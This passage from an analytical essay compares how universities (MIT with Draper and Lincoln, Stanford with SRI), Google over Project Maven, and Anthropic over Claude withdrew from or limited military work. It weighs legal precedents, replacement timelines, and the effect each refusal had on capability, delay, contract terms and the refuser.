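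The Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights (FAIR), a group of law schools and professors, sued, arguing that the law forced them to help spread a message they opposed. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected their argument. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress could have directly ordered universities to admit recruiters under its constitutional power to raise armies, so it could also make access a condition of funding. The law regulated what the schools did rather than what they said, so their staff could still protest against the recruiters they admitted.

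That freedom to protest is the main reason the law treats a funding condition differently from a punishment for speech. Under a lawful condition, the recipient knows what it must do for the money and can still criticize the government. If the government withdraws funding because of criticism, recipients can keep the money only by staying quiet, and others learn to stay quiet too. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court applied the protection against such punishment to a Kansas trash hauler who said his county had ended his contract because he criticized its officials. The county could have dropped him for poor service or a high price, but not simply for his opinions.

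There are also limits on the conditions the government can attach to funding. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for funding. It could decide which activities to pay for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the program.

The two Anthropic rulings fall on different sides of this distinction. Judge Lin treated Anthropic more like the trash hauler, while the D.C. Circuit treated it like a law school that turned recruiters away, reasoning that it could have accepted "any lawful use" and kept campaigning for stricter laws.

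*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* gives the government good support for refusing to buy from a company that rejects its terms, but much less for Hegseth's boycott. The Solomon Amendment was a statute that withheld the government's own money. It applied to every university, and administrators could read the consequences in advance. Hegseth tried to stop private companies from doing business with one supplier, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it.

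The government might also use Roberts's reasoning to defend measures milder than the Defense Production Act. If the act lets it compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, it can presumably make the same terms a condition of a contract. But the Pentagon can already choose its own contract terms without this argument, and nobody has established that the act lets it rewrite a supplier's terms.

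The universities also gave up less. They had to offer recruiters the same rooms and interview schedules as other employers, whereas Anthropic would have had to supply its own product for uses it considered dangerous. The Solomon Amendment has never required a university to accept classified or weapons research, so MIT could admit recruiters and still keep secret research out of its campus laboratories.

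## Whether withdrawal changes what the military gets

People who favor selling to the military often argue that a refusal only moves the work to somebody else. This claim mixes up four possible effects:

- **Capability:** whether anyone builds the system
- **Timing:** how soon the military gets it
- **Terms:** what limits, oversight and price come with it
- **The refuser:** what the university or company becomes afterwards

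The effect on the military also depends on how an institution withdraws. When a university severs a laboratory, the military may lose nothing, because the staff, equipment and contracts leave together. A company that declines a contract keeps its engineers, so the military has to find other people who can do the work.

### Draper Laboratory after MIT

MIT took three years to separate the Draper Laboratory, partly to keep it intact. A task force considered making the laboratory an employee-owned business or a division of a large defense contractor, then chose an independent nonprofit. John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, supported the change, and the government agreed to transfer every contract to the new corporation. This account comes from *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's anniversary history by Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag. O'Connor served on the task force, so the book's praise for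 the task force deserves some caution.

MIT's limits held up one missile proposal. In the 1969–70 academic year, a standing committee under the chemist John Sheehan, nicknamed the "Morals Committee", reviewed the laboratories' proposals. Draper's engineers wanted to design the guidance system for Trident I, the Navy's next submarine missile, but MIT delayed the proposal because the work might break the new rule on weapons. The Navy gave them the job in 1971, so the delay lasted about two years at most. They started the design while the laboratory still belonged to MIT, since the separation was not complete until 1973. The Navy deployed Trident I in October 1979, and Morgan and colleagues do not link the delay to any slip in the missile's schedule.

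The 1969 protesters objected to Poseidon because it carried several warheads. Draper later designed the guidance for the Air Force's MX missile, which first flew in 1983 and could carry ten warheads, and for Trident II, which the Navy deployed in 1990.

Independence also left the laboratory with fewer constraints. It no longer needed MIT's approval for proposals, and it could charge a fee on its contracts and spend the money on research it chose. In 1983, activists put a measure on the Cambridge ballot to make the city a "nuclear free zone", which would have threatened Draper's missile work there. Draper campaigned against the measure with donations from across the country, and MIT's president, Paul Gray, publicly opposed it. Voters rejected it by 60 percent to 40.

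After MIT gave up responsibility for Draper's missile work, many people at MIT stayed involved with the laboratory, and MIT still trained some of the people who did that work. Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* reports that a third of Draper's board had MIT affiliations in 1979, and that more than 300 MIT students worked, studied or did research there in a year. In its catalogue, MIT told students about "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles", while Draper listed the Trident I and cruise missiles in its annual report. By 1998, 725 MIT graduate students had completed degrees as Draper Fellows, doing their thesis research on the laboratory's projects.

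The laboratory had more than 2,000 employees at the peak of the Apollo program. The Harvard Crimson (1969) put the laboratory's Pentagon funding at half its budget, which implies a total budget of about $54 million. It grew through the 1970s and into the 1980s, despite predictions that it would not survive alone. Then the Cold War ended and the Trident II development program wound down, and the staff shrank from just over 2,000 in 1988 to 1,104 in 1995.

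Draper has since recovered. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives revenue of $942 million and more than 2,500 employees, the most in its history. Adjusted for consumer prices, that revenue is about twice the 1969 budget. Much of the work is still missile guidance. In October 2023, the Navy awarded Draper, without competition, a Trident II contract worth up to $2.24 billion, and HigherGov records a single bid. Draper said the contract also covers early work on the next generation of the weapon. The Navy added $453.9 million in December 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Navy awards $454 million D5 contract mod to Draper Lab* (2025).

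### SRI after Stanford

SRI also kept its military customers, but it did less well as a business. Its revenue rose from about $65 million in 1968 to $163 million in 1981, according to Woodward's company history, *SRI International, Inc*. That didn't quite keep up with consumer prices, which would have required about $170 million. By 1991, when revenue reached $300 million, SRI also owned the former RCA research laboratories in New Jersey. It lost $15.8 million that year.

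SRI had roughly 3,000 employees in 1968 and 1,400 in the early 2000s, and it now reports 1,500. Woodward blames the losses of the early 1990s partly on a failed move into management consulting, which SRI had tried because government contracts were getting harder to win. Independence may have made the bad years worse. INFORMS's *A History of Stanford Research Institute* notes that SRI had no endowment to draw on in those years, whereas Stanford had advanced it money in the 1940s.

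In 1969, about a tenth of SRI's research was classified work on chemical and biological warfare and counterinsurgency. After the separation, SRI continued classified research, particularly on radar and communications. SRI's *Delivering the technologies that keep America safe* also lists a combat-training system for pilots in the early 1970s, teams of robots that could map unfamiliar buildings, and speech-translation software for American troops in Iraq.

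It is unclear how long the chemical-weapons and counterinsurgency projects lasted. If they shrank, President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 and the departure of American forces from Vietnam in 1973 are more likely reasons than the separation.

After Stanford banned classified research, a large part of the affected work moved to other organizations, though the figures don't show that all of it did. Employees who left for SRI took contracts worth about two-fifths of the affected total with them, and six others started their own businesses, as Leslie recounts. The rest of the work may have ended, moved elsewhere or continued in an unclassified form.

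Stanford also kept earning money from SRI's military contracts after giving up any say over them, because SRI paid for its independence with a share of its revenue.

### Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT kept

Lincoln is a useful comparison because MIT never severed it. After 1973, both Draper and Lincoln followed the defense budget, which suggests that ownership was not the main influence on how they developed. In the early 1990s, Lincoln's Pentagon funding fell by about 20 percent in two years, MIT News reported, while Draper was laying off staff. Draper probably shrank more because it depended so heavily on one missile program.

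Changes in Pentagon spending also complicate any comparison that begins in the early 1970s. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, an article in the activist magazine Science for the People, calculated that Pentagon spending on basic research fell by nearly half in real terms between 1965–66 and the mid-1970s, then rose by about 8 percent a year. Much of the work at Draper and SRI was closer to engineering than to basic research, but a laboratory that became independent near the bottom of a slump could have grown because spending recovered, rather than because it was independent.

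MIT still runs Lincoln Laboratory at no profit or loss, under a contract that lasts until March 2030 and that the government can extend by five years. According to the laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026), it committed $1.42 billion across its contracts in the 2025 fiscal year. It made 55 technology transfers at the government's direction in 2025. About 77 percent went into a Pentagon program, and 30 percent reached operational use.

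One of the transferred technologies is a cheap interceptor for shooting down drones. It is defensive but hard to reconcile with the trustees' 1969 order against developing weapons for operational use. MIT kept Lincoln because its work was further from finished hardware than Draper's, but that difference has not lasted.

MIT has more formal authority over Lincoln than over Draper. MIT's president appoints an advisory board that reviews the direction of Lincoln's programs twice a year. But former military officials and defense executives hold many of the seats, and a separate committee of Pentagon officials reviews the proposed program every year. MIT kept a right to object by keeping the laboratory, but it does not appear to use that right to oppose work merely because it involves weapons.

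MIT also kept a financial reason not to object, because a university that shares overhead with a defense laboratory benefits when the laboratory grows. When Lincoln Laboratory cut jobs in 1994, MIT had to spread its research overhead over a smaller base, which raised the cost of sponsored research on campus, MIT News reported.

### Who took over Project Maven

Google's contract for Project Maven ran out in March 2019, nine months after the company told its staff it would not renew. In December 2019, Business Insider reported that Palantir had taken over Google's part. Anduril, a defense start-up, was also working on Maven by then, and Amazon and Microsoft took on subcontracts. In 2024, the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the maximum to about $1.3 billion.

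In 2018, Google employees protested against Maven, software that labeled objects in drone footage. By 2026, Maven was helping the military choose and strike targets in Iran. Google's departure did not stop the program, but nobody has established whether it slowed the program down. The Pentagon had months to find other contractors while Google finished its work, and it is impossible to know how quickly Maven would have developed if Google had stayed.

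Google changed more than Maven did, at least for a while. It kept its public rule against building weapons for almost seven years, then dropped the rule and again competed for the kind of work it had given up. Palantir built Claude into Maven, so the program again depended on a developer with published limits on military use.

### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon had begun lining up alternatives before it broke with Anthropic. xAI's agreement for classified networks became public four days before the designation, and OpenAI's came within hours of it. About two months later, the Pentagon had eight suppliers.

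Moving the work took much longer than signing the contracts. A new model has to pass security approval and testing on each network, and users have to check that it can do the old one's tasks. The Pentagon missed Trump's six-month deadline and expected to finish moving its classified work by October, about seven months after his order. By Michael's account, Maven had switched well before that, so the Pentagon seems to have started with the system where Claude had the most direct role in combat.

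Judge Lin's injunction against Trump's order may also have reduced the urgency, although the Pentagon remained free to switch.

No official figure for the cost of the replacement appears to be public. The administration was reportedly ready to use its powers to keep Claude until it was replaced, which suggests that commanders expected an abrupt loss to hurt. They did not face one, because Anthropic had offered to keep supplying the model during a transition. MIT had likewise kept Draper running until the contracts moved, and Google had completed its Maven contract. These cases show what happens when a supplier leaves in an orderly way, so they are poor evidence about one that stops work overnight.

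The replacement was also incomplete, since the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos while the rest of the Pentagon was preparing to stop using Claude. The Pentagon apparently wanted Anthropic's model for the NSA's work, though it accepted another company's for most tasks.

### The growth of GenAI.mil

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over GenAI.mil, which grew without Claude. The platform had 80,000 users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, nearly half of the department's 3.5 million personnel (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Users relied on it for tasks ranging from job descriptions to reports for Congress.

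The figures come from Michael, who had an interest in showing that the Pentagon was managing well. He attributed the low initial use partly to confusion among staff. Constantin attributes the later growth to clearer instructions and the addition of Google's Gemini, but Gemini was on the platform from the start. OpenAI's decision in February to add ChatGPT may have helped.

The Pentagon adopted AI for office work despite one developer's absence. The user counts are much weaker evidence about the effect on intelligence analysis or targeting, where a small difference in reliability could matter more than the number of users.

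### The four effects in each case

| Case | Did anyone build the capability? | Was there a delay? | What happened to the terms? | What became of the refuser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper | Yes, largely the same people | One proposal waited two years at most | MIT's review of weapons work ended | MIT gave up responsibility, but its students stayed involved |
| SRI | Yes for radar and communications; unclear for chemical weapons and counterinsurgency | None known | Stanford sold it without restrictions | Stanford closed its campus to classified research and took a share of SRI's revenue |
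| Lincoln (not severed) | Yes | Does not apply | MIT kept oversight but now allows some weapons work | MIT still shares overhead with a defense laboratory |
| Google and Maven | Yes, Palantir and others | Unknown | Unknown | Google kept a ban on weapons work until 2025 |
| Anthropic and Claude | Yes for most uses, with rivals' models | About seven months to move all classified work | Weaker limits on weapons; OpenAI won a clause on purchased data | Anthropic kept its two prohibitions and lost military work |

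In every case where somebody withdrew, the military still got most of what it wanted. This record is discouraging if the purpose of a refusal is to prevent a capability, but less so if an institution wants to stop taking part. Stanford's campus did become more open, and Anthropic did not have to supply Claude for uses it considered dangerous.

Draper's separation removed the only university committee that had held up a missile proposal, so critics who wanted less weapons research lost a way to get it. Anthropic's refusal, by contrast, may have improved the terms of one rival's contract.

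### Delay, price and rivals' terms

A refusal could be worthwhile even if another supplier eventually does the work, because the delay gives Congress time to act and a war may end before the system is ready. In Anthropic's case, though, the Pentagon kept using Claude during the delay, including in the war with Iran.

Losing a supplier can also raise the price, because the remaining suppliers face less competition. This effect was probably small for AI, since eight companies were willing to sell, but the prices are not public. The Navy would have a much harder time if Draper refused to work on Trident.

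Public attention had a clearer effect. xAI's agreement drew little scrutiny because it came a few days before Anthropic's refusal made surveillance and autonomous weapons a national issue. OpenAI's agreement drew a lot of scrutiny. The controversy probably led the company to seek its March clause on purchased data, since it had announced the deal without one, though it might have sought the clause anyway.

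Timing may have helped OpenAI as well. It was negotiating while the Pentagon was removing Claude, so officials had reason to keep the replacement's developer satisfied. By the time Google signed in late April, the Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI and xAI and had less need to make concessions.

If the Pentagon had offered OpenAI's terms to every developer, as OpenAI asked, one company's refusal could have raised the minimum restrictions across the industry. The earlier dispute may explain why Google's contract mentions Anthropic's red lines, but the wording does not appear to bind the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal therefore seems to have influenced what rivals felt they had to mention, but to have secured a firmer limit in only one known contract.

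### Why AI developers are in a different position

The laboratories depended on the government for most of their income and had skills that few others had. If Draper's engineers had actually refused the work in 1971, they might have delayed Trident by years, but the laboratory could also have closed. MIT never found out, because it let the engineers continue under another owner.

AI developers can afford to refuse more easily than Draper could. Anthropic sells mainly to civilian customers, and its revenue grew during the dispute, though a court was blocking the worst of the government's measures. But an AI developer's refusal also usually deprives the military of less than Draper's would have. Anthropic's closest rivals sell similar products, and one of them had a deal ready the same day.

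The evidence on AI also covers only months, while the evidence on the laboratories covers half a century. Developers release new models so often that a supplier the Pentagon can easily replace this year may have the only suitable product next year. The NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests that a developer has the most influence when its model can do something no rival model can.
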